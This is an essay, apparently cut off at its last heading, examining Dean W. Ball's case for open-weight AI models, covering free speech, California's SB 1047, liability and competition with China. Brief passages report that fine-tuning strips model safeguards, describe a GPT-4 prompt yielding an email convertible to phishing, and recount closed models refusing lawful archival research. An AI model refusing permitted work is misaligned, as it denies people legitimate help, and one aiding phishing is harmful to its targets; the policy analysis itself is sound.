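# Dean W. Ball's defense of open-weight AI models

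## Who Dean Ball is and why he values open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people use the model through an app or programming interface. Dean W. Ball, an American writer on technology policy, has argued since January 2024 that governments should not ban open-weight models or burden their developers with special liability.

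Many people, including Ball, call these models "open source", but the term also has a stricter sense. In the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), its director, James Landay, would reserve the term for models released with their code, tooling and training data, or at least an auditable account of the data. Landay calls the release of weights alone "open distribution". A developer can open or close each ingredient separately, so the law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treats compute, data, source code, weights and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) as separate questions. Ball knew in 2024 that the term was disputed and chose the looser sense.

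A developer cannot take published weights back. Every request to a closed model passes through its operator's servers, so the operator can suspend an account, fix a fault or block a kind of question for everyone at once. Copies of an open-weight model sit on machines that the developer does not control. Users can remove the model's safeguards, the measures that make it refuse harmful requests, by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*, this takes little expertise or money, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, carries thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed. Ball never disputed this, and wrote in 2024 that one should assume some users will lift the restrictions. His argument from liberty depends on the same permanence that alarms his critics, because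 no government can order a developer to withdraw a model that nobody can recall.

### Ball's career

Ball has also written about public finance, urban infrastructure and prisoner re-entry. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dean Woodley Ball*, he began his writing career as a research fellow at George Mason University's market-oriented Mercatus Center. He writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional. In 2025 he was a senior adviser on AI in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy. While in government he also advised the National Science Foundation and, according to the Hoover Institution, co-chaired the steering committee of the pilot for a National AI Research Resource. He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think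 tank. The foundation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gave his starting date at OpenAI as July 6, 2026. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described the job as leading a new team on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. He made his main arguments for openness before joining OpenAI, whose leading models are closed.

### The January 2024 essay

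Ball set out the case for open models in an early Hyperdimensional essay, *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* President Biden's executive order on AI had directed the Commerce Secretary to recommend a policy on open models, and some people who were worried about catastrophic risks wanted to ban such models. The title comes from Richard Stallman, a founder of the free software movement, who used "free" to describe what users may do with a program, as in "free speech", rather than its price, as in "free beer".

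Ball's essay compares AI to open-source software. He asks why companies give away so much software they could sell, and answers with transaction costs, the economist Ronald Coase's term for the expense of finding, negotiating and enforcing deals. Few firms can write every component of a modern website, and fewer can keep all of it secure for years. Shared code means they don't have to do either. Newly hired programmers already know the popular tools, contributors around the world review the code continuously, and a firm that dislikes one tool can alter it or switch to another without waiting for a contract to run out. Ball sees no reason to think these forces won't affect AI too. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, still uses the comparison and opens with the same history of open-source software.

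Some of the case for open-source software carries over to open-weight models better than the rest. Peer review works for software because a programmer can read the code, spot a mistake and send a correction back to the shared project, but nobody can proofread the several billion numbers that make up a model's weights. Nobel and colleagues devote the first part of their taxonomy of openness to getting beyond the software analogy, starting with the difference between weights and source code.

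Freedom from a vendor carries over much more easily. Ball imagines a company that wants to use a language model in its internal processes and may need to change the model's behavior in ways the vendor does not allow. It may also need the model to stay the same, but vendors update closed models without notice. Somebody asking for recipe ideas will not care about such changes, but a firm generating millions of highly specific words a day might. The company may also not want to hand over sensitive data or depend for years on a supplier whose policies or leadership could change. Ball admits that closed vendors can address many of these worries and have a strong commercial incentive to do so. His evidence that openness would often win anyway was how often companies choose open-source software. There was little comparable evidence for AI in January 2024, when the best open models still trailed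 GPT-4.

The essay's national argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Ball holds that inventions make people richer only when they are widely used, and that cheap, adaptable, freely copied software spread the web faster than proprietary products would have. A country that led in AI research but restricted open models could therefore have "less to show for it" than its laboratories promised. This is plausible but hard to verify. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, and found that five of the ten most downloaded in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But downloads measure interest rather than economic effect, and the report found few studies of that effect. It relied instead on estimates for related technologies, including a projection that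 open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, so the size of the benefit still has to be inferred by analogy with software.

Ball's next premise is that open weights help safety research. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, need the weights to examine its internal computations, because a programming interface shows them only inputs and outputs. Ball could point to work already done on open models in interpretability and in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, and he wrote that some of its insights would be impossible to get from a closed model. This is probably his firmest practical point for outside researchers. But weights are the finished product, and Landay describes what researchers cannot do with them alone. They cannot trace how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, properly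 audit how it represents different populations, or test a new architecture at the scale where new behavior appears. Most of what people call open-source AI lets researchers study a model but not how its developer made it, a gap that Ball's looser definition does not address.

The last premise is about people whose lawful work closed models refuse to help with. Ball's example is a historian who wants a language model to analyze many archival documents, some containing racist or sexist language. The leading closed models of the time handled such material badly because their filters reacted to the words and ignored the purpose. Ball adds that when the venture capitalist Patrick Blumenthal built a version of GPT-4 that winter to answer questions about newly released court documents on Jeffrey Epstein, OpenAI blocked it without explanation. He also recalls that early versions of ChatGPT would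 praise the reasoning of *Roe v. Wade* but refuse to praise that of *Dobbs*, the decision that overturned it, though he notes that by the time of writing ChatGPT would usually do both.

That last concession shows how quickly particular refusals go out of date, and a critic could fairly answer that better filters will solve the historian's problem. Ball's argument, though, is about who should decide what people may do with a language model. He accepts that companies may set whatever limits suit their product and reputation, but he thinks the law, rather than a company's policy, defines acceptable conduct for everyone. He therefore argues that governments should police illicit uses of AI and not regulate the models themselves.

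### Free speech and the cryptography precedent

Ball also wrote that AI models are products of mathematical knowledge, and that there is a good argument from existing precedent that the First Amendment protects them as a form of expression. If so, the government could not broadly restrict their distribution. He cited the fight over cryptography in the 1990s, when federal rules classed encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. Ball wrote that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals found these rules unconstitutional in 1996, and that the government relaxed them soon afterwards.

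The case is *Bernstein v. United States*, and Ball mismatches the court and the year. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* gives the sequence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 over the rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. Marilyn Patel, a federal district judge, issued the 1996 rulings. She held in April that source code can count as speech and in December that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. By then the government had moved regulation of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, and in August 1997 Patel ruled against the new regulations as well.

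A Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her on May 6, 1999, but its decision never took effect. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) announced a petition in June and said the export rules remained in full force. On September 30 the Ninth Circuit (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion and voted to rehear the case before a larger group of its judges, but the rehearing never happened. The government loosened the regulations, the court dismissed the appeal in April 2000 and sent the case back, and in 2003 Patel ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

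Ball's precedent consists of trial court rulings and a withdrawn appellate opinion, but it still has some value because other courts took up the reasoning. According to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied the amendment to a program for decoding DVDs but upheld an order against distributing it, which shows that courts can treat code as speech and still let the government restrict it.

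Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has a more basic objection, which would stand even if *Bernstein* were good law. The Ninth Circuit panel protected source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressly left aside object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Weights resemble object code. A programmer can read a few lines of Python and see what they do, but a model's weights are a very long list of numbers, and even a skilled engineer has to run the model or analyze it by computer to learn anything from them. Rozenshtein argues that weights do not become speech just because they convey information about the model. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which is not speech even though taking it apart is the best way to learn how it works.

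Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, reach the same conclusion and classify distributing weights as conduct. The legal scholars who wrote Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disagreed about the merits of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but agreed that the free-speech case against it was "quite weak". Another Lawfare article makes a serious argument on Ball's side. It argues that language models, unlike models of protein folding or the game of Go, are models of expression itself, so laws restricting them should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply.

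By the middle of 2026 Ball himself had moved away from the simple version of the argument. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he urged lawyers to get past "'code is speech' copium" (slang for a comforting delusion) and look for the facts that would best show the creation, distribution and use of frontier AI to be protected expression. The emphasis on use is promising because Rozenshtein allows that limits on sharing weights might violate the rights of users who need them to run a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though the game's object code is not speech. He doubts that this matters much in practice, because most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud. But Ball's historian cannot do the work on a closed model, and so would make a better plaintiff than a developer claiming that the weights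 themselves are speech.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks a victory in court could backfire. If judges barred the government from controlling how people use a model, he expects it would instead stop developers from training the model or stop the public from getting it.

### Open weights as insurance

The argument from liberty became prominent in Ball's case in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Ball described the dispute in *Clawed*, a Hyperdimensional essay. Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified work under a contract that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans or to control lethal weapons that select and kill targets without a human involved. The Trump administration accepted those terms when it expanded the deal in July 2025.

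It then changed its mind. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and on February 26 the company refused. Hegseth announced that he would treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk and bar military contractors from doing any business with it. Taken literally, the ban would have cut the company off from chips and cloud computing. The formal designation followed in early March and was far narrower, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*.

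Ball thought the military probably should not accept policy limits from a supplier and that suppliers probably should not try to set them. He wrote that the reasonable response was to cancel the contract. He was alarmed that the government instead set out to damage a company for refusing its terms, which he saw as an attack on private property and on speech. Courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted legally. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that a federal judge in California called the designation unlawful retaliation. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the D.C. Circuit, ruling on a parallel designation under a different law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one on September 25. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit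 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and he expects the court to do so.

As news of the formal designation broke, Ball discussed it with Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute AI2. In the interview, which Lambert published as *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Ball said he had taken up AI policy because of this kind of conflict. He expects people to depend on advanced AI in daily life and to speak and act through it. He thinks real national security concerns will involve the government whatever anyone prefers, and that it will also have worse motives, because citizens can use AI to challenge those in power. The government can regulate the commercial relationship through which a closed model reaches its users. Ball called open weight "the insurance policy"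 because weights that people already hold do not depend on such a relationship.

He added that foreign officials had come to the same worry on their own. They told him they feared that an American president angry with Brazil, for instance, might switch off public services that ran on American closed models. Soon afterward, the US government showed that it could cut off access to closed models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Users of an open-weight model would have kept their access. Two weeks later, Mowshowitz reports, the department let more than 100 selected American institutions use Mythos 5 again, while the general public still waited for Fable 5.

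This insurance also covers the government. An army can download an open-weight model and use it for surveillance or autonomous weapons without anyone's permission, a worry Lambert raised at the start of the conversation. In *Clawed*, Ball praised the AI companies for caring about limits on these uses, but no supplier could insist on those limits if the weights were open. He argues in the same essay that the law has to restrain what governments do with AI, though he also writes that passing a law has become something of a joke in contemporary America.

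Lambert doubted how much the policy would achieve. He imagined someone releasing a two-trillion-parameter model far better than any other open one (parameters are, roughly, the individual numbers that make up the weights). Running it might take eighty servers of Nvidia's H100 chips at $100,000 a day. Its owner would also need experts and a harness, the software that gives a model tools and makes it a working assistant like Claude. The example was hypothetical in March, but by August Stanford HAI was describing an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Ball answered Lambert that distrust of closed models would create demand for alternatives, but admitted that the demand might not be met. He called himself bullish on open models in the long run and fairly bearish for the next five years, partly because of what they cost to build.

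The hardware problem adds expense and also weakens the liberty argument. Ball observed in 2024 that most people would run even open models on machines rented from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Those companies sell to the military, and Hegseth's threat to Anthropic worked through such suppliers. People who rent the computer still depend on a company, although they can move the weights to a different host. Open weights protect users most when the model is small enough to run on their own equipment.

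It also covers only what developers have already released. In July 2026, Lambert (2026) warned in *6 months to live for open models* that pending policy could make open models "a permanent second class citizen", because the government was using closed models to test the kind of controls it might extend to open ones. Such controls would leave existing downloads in place but stop new ones, and a model that nobody can replace loses value as stronger closed models are released.

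## Developer liability and the fight over California's SB 1047

Ball's January 2024 essay argued that governments should police illicit uses of AI and leave the models alone. On February 7, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the models. It placed safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models and let the state's Attorney General sue those who failed to meet them. The bill did not ban open weights by name, but Ball warned in his Hyperdimensional essay *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models".

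### The bill as introduced

The first version applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to any model likely to perform about as well. Before training such a model, its developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a "hazardous capability" or came close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications.

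A hazardous capability was one that made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, crimes on the same scale committed by a model acting autonomously, and comparable threats. The developer had to certify its determination under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

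A developer that could not certify could still train the model under stricter rules. It had to secure the weights, be able to shut the model down, follow official guidance and write a safety plan. Before release, it needed reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from using the model or a modified version to cause one of the listed disasters. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

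Ball incorrectly wrote that a developer who was simply wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. As Mowshowitz noted in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, the perjury penalty was for deliberate lies, and the March version expressly excused good-faith errors. Ball also quoted the duties on release without the qualifier "reasonable safeguards", which made them look like absolute guarantees.

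Ball's point about the timing of certification was stronger. Developers can roughly forecast a model's benchmark scores before training, but not every ability it will have. Mowshowitz replied in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* that certifying before training was optional in practice, because a developer could train under the stricter rules and certify afterwards.

### What the amendments changed

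Mowshowitz thought that at most three existing models, all closed, could meet the original definition. Ball worried about cheaper models that would catch up later. He had reason to, because an April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) set its threshold at the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training became more efficient, small companies would have reached that threshold too. By June the bill covered a newly trained model only if its computing power also cost more than $100 million, which resolved this concern.

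The version the California Legislature passed at the end of August dropped the certification under penalty of perjury. It required developers to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, the bill's new term for disasters similar to those on the original list. Developers also had to publish a redacted safety plan, hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2026, report safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance.

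The amendments also narrowed the shutdown rule. The April draft had defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies and modified versions on computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying who that person was. The final text required developers to be able to stop only those they controlled, so a company could publish weights without having to be able to shut down every downloaded copy.

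Lawmakers replaced the Frontier Model Division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including one member from the open-source community. In the Hyperdimensional essay *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball wrote that the board was essentially the old division under a new name and predicted that its safety guidance would turn into rules. He had also objected that the bill held developers responsible for other people's modifications and judged their conduct against an unsettled standard, and the amendments fixed neither problem.

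### Why Ball thought open models could not comply

Ball's argument begins with the control a developer gives up by publishing weights. On the Lawfare podcast episode *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), he used the example of Meta, which then published the most prominent open models and could not see how people modified or used them.

The bill nevertheless made the original developer responsible for some modified versions of its model. The developer's safety plan had to assess the risks of later modifications, and the developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not enable a critical harm. A developer of closed models could meet that duty by restricting fine-tuning and watching for abuse. A developer that released its weights would have had to do all of this work beforehand.

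Ball then asked how much work would be enough. The field had no agreed tests or safety standards, and he thought nobody knew what "materially enabled" would mean in court. The bill required judges to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers and how rigorously the developer managed risks. But these factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a company could follow a good plan and still lose. Ball feared that this would amount in practice to strict liability, where a developer is liable however careful it was.

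Ball illustrated how hard it is to recognize a harmful request from its wording with an experiment on GPT-4. He posed as the IT director of a wastewater plant and asked, in broken English, for an email telling employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote it, and a hacker would need only to add a malicious link to turn it into a phishing email. The experiment is weak evidence about the bill, however, because people have written phishing emails for decades and the bill concerned disasters that a model made significantly easier.

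Ball concluded from these steps that publishing the most capable future models would become legally untenable. He explicitly excluded the models of 2024. A company that gave away a model costing hundreds of millions of dollars would face open-ended liability for what strangers did with it, so its lawyers would tell it to keep the weights private. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from a different reading of the bill. It argued that the bill as written would cover almost no large models, but that a version that did cover them would block all large open-source development.

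### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model and publishes the weights. A year later a stranger spends $50,000 fine-tuning a copy for hacking and uses it to cause $600 million in damage to water utilities. The stranger has committed serious crimes under any version of the bill, but the developer's legal position depends on the version.

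Under the early bill, a developer's officers could face prosecution for perjury if it had knowingly lied in its certificate. An honest mistake would not be perjury, but the bill's protection for good-faith errors applied only if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. An attack a year later would come too late for the developer to qualify, so it would have to argue that its determination had been reasonable, although the definition of a hazardous capability included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. If the developer had released the model without a certificate, the dispute would be over its safeguards and the risk that remained at release. The Attorney General could seek damages for the victims and a penalty of up to 10% of the development cost, excluding labor.

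Under the final bill, the Attorney General would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that its model materially enabled the attack. The developer could defend itself by showing that the model supplied only information an ordinary person could find elsewhere, because the bill excluded harms from such information. If the developer lost, the penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power, or $15 million in this case, and damages could be many times larger.

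Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned another developer's model would take on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3×10^25 operations. Meeting both conditions created a new covered model and made that person its developer. Commentators usually mention only the $10 million condition.

The bill's final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the stranger's $50,000 fine-tuning in the example. The exclusion appears to be a drafting error, since the June version had no minimum cost for derivatives. It might not have protected the developer from liability anyway, because the Attorney General could have argued that releasing the original model materially enabled the attack.

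### Computers and liability waivers

Ball asked readers to imagine a similar law in 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm done with a computer. He thought everyone, including Wiener, knew that such a law would have left the computer industry worse off. He had made the argument more sharply in an April email, which economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*. There he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

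The comparison is a fair warning about what happens when lawmakers hold toolmakers responsible for every use of a tool. But it does not fit the amended bill, under which a developer would have been liable only if it failed to take reasonable care and its model materially contributed to a disaster of a certain size. The comparison also depends on advanced AI being the same kind of general tool as a personal computer, which was the point in dispute. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay wrote that the law lets people sell chainsaws but not bazookas, and that somebody has to test a new product to find out which it resembles.

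Open-source licenses typically disclaim liability for whatever the software does, and Ball credited these waivers, which protect lone volunteers and trillion-dollar companies alike, with much of open source's success. SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that waived liability for violating the bill or shifted that liability to users. This was a departure from normal practice in software. But even without the bill, waivers would not have settled the water-utility case, because a license binds only the people who accept it and the utilities had not accepted one.

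### The supporters' replies

Supporters answered first that hardly anyone would have to comply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called the requirements "not onerous" and pointed to the $100 million threshold. A startup, a university laboratory or a hobbyist adapting somebody else's model would have no duties under the bill. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, written by someone who had once thought the bill ill-conceived, found its final conditions for open models reasonable because users took on duties only after spending $10 million on modifications. These thresholds refute the idea that SB 1047 would have crushed small developers directly, but they do less to answer Ball's worry that small developers would suffer indirectly if the few companies able to build a frontier model stopped releasing the weights.

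The bill's supporters also had a good answer to the complaint about vagueness. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and the Senate committee noted that Californians were already responsible for injuries they caused by a lack of ordinary care. The utilities in the example could have sued the developer with or without SB 1047. Courts apply the standard to new technologies without waiting for experts to agree on every test, and the Assembly committee observed that the leading companies already claimed to carry out the risk assessments the bill called for. The bill did go beyond ordinary law by explicitly covering modified versions of a model and by letting the state act before any harm occurred. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's essay pointed out that manufacturers are not usually liable for products their customers have altered.

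The strongest case for the bill and Ball's objection to it both start from the fact that a developer cannot recall or repair weights it has published. Under negligence law, people must take more care when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. On this view, a developer should test an open model more thoroughly before release because it is hard to control afterward, and that difficulty does not excuse the developer. Mowshowitz added that critics who called a safety requirement a ban on open models were conceding that those models were unsafe and that nobody could fix them.

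Ball came close to accepting this. He wrote in August that AI might become so dangerous that releasing it without mandatory testing would be wildly irresponsible, and that a company might publish the weights anyway. In that case, he said, something like the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". He denied that this was the situation in 2024, and he thought lawmakers should respond to known facts rather than predictions. He also wrote that he was not wedded to open-source frontier AI and would change his mind if the evidence changed. He therefore disagreed with the bill's supporters mostly about how much evidence of danger the state needs before it acts. Waiting is riskier for open models than for closed ones, because published weights cannot be recalled.

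### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and he wanted regulation based on more evidence about how AI was developing. Ball found the veto message confusing but thought the objection about targeting only the largest models had some merit. OpenAI had just released its o1 models, which improved their answers by using more computing power on each question and appeared to fall below the bill's training threshold.

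On the Lawfare podcast that week, Ball praised the bill's provision for publishing safety plans. He called it "just a good idea in general for the industry" and said it would have helped courts work out what reasonable care meant. He thought audits and whistleblower protections might also be worth saving, preferably in a federal law. When Rozenshtein suggested that the bill's kill switch requirement would have ended advanced open models, Ball corrected him and gave the drafters credit for removing it for such models. But he still could not see how anyone could lawfully publish the far more capable models he expected in three or four years.

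Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the transparency requirements but dropped the special liability. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties, according to Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025), require developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, publish a report before launching a new frontier model and let employees raise safety concerns. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation. SB 53 covers open-weight developers but does not require them to keep control of modified copies. If the attack on the water utilities happened today, California could fine the developer for breaking its disclosure duties, but the $600 million claim would depend on ordinary negligence law.

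New York took longer to reach the same position. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the AI Alliance, which speaks for open-source developers, objected that it made them liable for misuse they could not prevent. Ball had made nearly the same complaint about SB 1047. According to DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The agreement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), centers on published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. It allows for the possibility that developers will file some of those reports about modified models. The amended law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

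Ball welcomed both SB 53 and the New York bill. He called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, and Project Liberty quotes him describing both bills as "technically sophisticated" and mostly realistic about what developers can do. He still wanted Congress to take over. In the autumn of 2025 he published a draft federal law in the Hyperdimensional essay *"Be It Enacted"*. The draft adopted California's disclosure duty for frontier developers and barred states from enacting several kinds of AI law for three years, including disclosure mandates like the New York bill, which was then awaiting Hochul's signature. Congress has since considered a broader measure, the proposed Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so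 far, but argued that its sweeping override of state laws would make it harmful on balance.

Ball's draft also showed how much his view of liability had changed. In 2024 he defended the waivers that shield software developers. By late 2025 he said he had changed his mind about the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, and trusted it to compensate people harmed by AI, at least for the next few years. That leaves open-weight developers facing the same uncertain standard of reasonable care that he had criticized in SB 1047, but the state would not write that standard into a special AI statute or use it to stop a release in advance.

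## Competition with China and who pays for open models

While California's lawmakers worried about disasters that a model might help someone cause, a common complaint in Washington was that China could also download open weights. Ball answered that complaint in November 2024 in the Hyperdimensional essay *On Civilizational Triumph*, but his answer didn't settle who would pay for open models as they became more expensive to build.

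### Llama and the Chinese military

In 2023, several Chinese military research institutions fine-tuned a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on public information about military affairs. Their version handled basic requests, such as describing the US Army Research Laboratory, better than comparable models without that training. Reuters reported that the institutions had built a tool to gather intelligence and inform operational decisions. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that the case showed gaps in enforcing restrictions on how people use open models. Ball interpreted Cheung's comment as an argument for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that, in Ball's description, would let the Commerce Department ban open frontier models.

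Ball called the episode the least impactful use of AI he had ever written about. The Llama model had 13 billion parameters, was 18 months old and ranked last, at 155th, on a popular public leaderboard. Chinese models ranked as high as sixth, ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1. China's military had better Chinese models available, and Ball assumed its government would prefer that it use them, just as the American military would prefer to use American ones.

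The rankings show that Meta had not given China a military advantage. Cheung's narrower complaint still stands, because a developer can forbid military use in a license but cannot enforce that ban on copies it does not control. The episode was trivial because the model was weak, and the same institutions could have downloaded a strong one just as easily.

### Open software as an American standard

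Ball's larger argument was that giving software away had made America powerful. Programming languages use English words such as "print" and "return", so programmers everywhere learn some English. Americans also wrote the most popular open-source licenses, which reflect American law and often send disputes to American courts. Ball was willing to bet that many kinds of Chinese weapons rely on American programming languages, and he saw this as a sign of victory rather than a leak. He thought China understood the advantage better than Americans did, because it was writing its own licenses that sent disputes to Chinese courts. Open software tends to set global standards, so he wanted America to lead in open models even if people in China used them for things Americans disliked.

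Ball's own evidence weakens the comparison with programming languages. A language remains a standard because people have written years of code in it, which makes switching expensive. A company can replace one open-weight model with another far more easily, so a country gains less lasting power from supplying the most popular one. Ball reported that more than a few American startups already preferred models from Alibaba and DeepSeek to American open ones, and in January 2024 he had praised open software because it let firms switch.

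Ball asked whether AI is more like a weapon or a programming language. America would never sell China a fighter jet, but it lets the Chinese military use Windows, Linux and PyTorch, Meta's free library for building AI models, all of which can help an army develop weapons. He expected AI to match neither exactly, but his instinct was that it would behave like other information technologies. He said he could be wrong, and that people who were sure of the weapons analogy were guessing too.

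Ball's instinct is harder to defend the more of the work a model does. Users of a programming language must supply the expertise themselves, but a model that could plan and carry out an attack would supply most of it. Open models were nowhere near that capable in 2024, so the evidence supported Ball's instinct then, but it supports it less with each generation of models.

He also feared that America might ban frontier open models within a year and hand the lead to China. Chinese models would then dominate poorer countries while America sold luxury AI, as BMW sells luxury cars. America passed no such ban, but China took the lead in open models anyway. When Lambert ranked the leading laboratories by their best models in July 2026, the only open-weight models on the list were Chinese. Regulation therefore cannot have been the main reason American companies fell behind. More likely reasons are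 that open models are expensive to build and the money is hard to earn back.

### DeepSeek r1 and the uses of local models

Another forecast in the November essay was more accurate. Ball expected someone, perhaps in China, to rediscover the technique behind OpenAI's o1 and publish it, possibly before the end of the year. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model r1 in January 2025. It also published versions as small as 1.5 billion parameters, which could run on an iPhone.

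Ball responded with the Hyperdimensional essay *Open-Source AI and the Future*. He thought supporters of open models relied too much on vague talk of decentralizing power, so he described what people might do with the models. A smoke detector could check the security cameras and call 911. A television could explain basketball tactics to its owner during a game. These devices would work without sending a household's data to a company, and their manufacturers would not each have to train a model from scratch.

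His examples for developing countries were more ambitious. Drones running local models could patrol for crime and help put out fires, and an AI school could produce whole curricula, films and games for each child. A government might be unwilling or legally unable to send the necessary data abroad, so it might have to use an open model. Ball also imagined AI as a trusted intermediary that could check a company's books for a prospective buyer without revealing the company's secrets, or analyze medical records for researchers who were not allowed to see them.

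He thought the countries whose models ran such services would gain soft power, because the services would depend on the values of the people who built them. This is a better argument for American influence than the use of English keywords, since a model used to teach children has far more chance to shape what they think. But a government that downloads an American model can fine-tune it to teach something else.

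Ball concluded that a ban on open source was "neither desirable nor, if we are being truthful, possible". A government can stop its own companies from publishing models, but no single government can stop foreign ones. Ball had written two months earlier that Washington could probably bully Meta into changing its strategy. An American ban was therefore possible, but it would mostly have removed American models from the competition. Ball wanted American models to compete. He thought Meta was the only American company with a chance of building the open models he had described, and he suggested reducing the legal risks that might deter OpenAI and Anthropic from publishing their older models.

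### The AI Action Plan

In government, Ball helped turn this view into policy. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives open models their own section. It makes much the same case about vendors, sensitive data and research as Ball's January 2024 essay, and adds that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research. Under the plan, developers still decide whether to publish their models, and the government's job is to "create a supportive environment".

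The plan's main practical proposal is a financial market for computing power. Buying a lot of computing power often requires a long contract with one of the largest cloud providers, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. The plan proposes spot and forward markets, like those for other commodities, so that these buyers could get computing power as they need it. It also recommends giving researchers wider access to computing and models, and helping smaller businesses adopt open models. These measures would make open models cheaper to build and use, but they would not fund the training of frontier open models.

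### Kimi K3 and the gap

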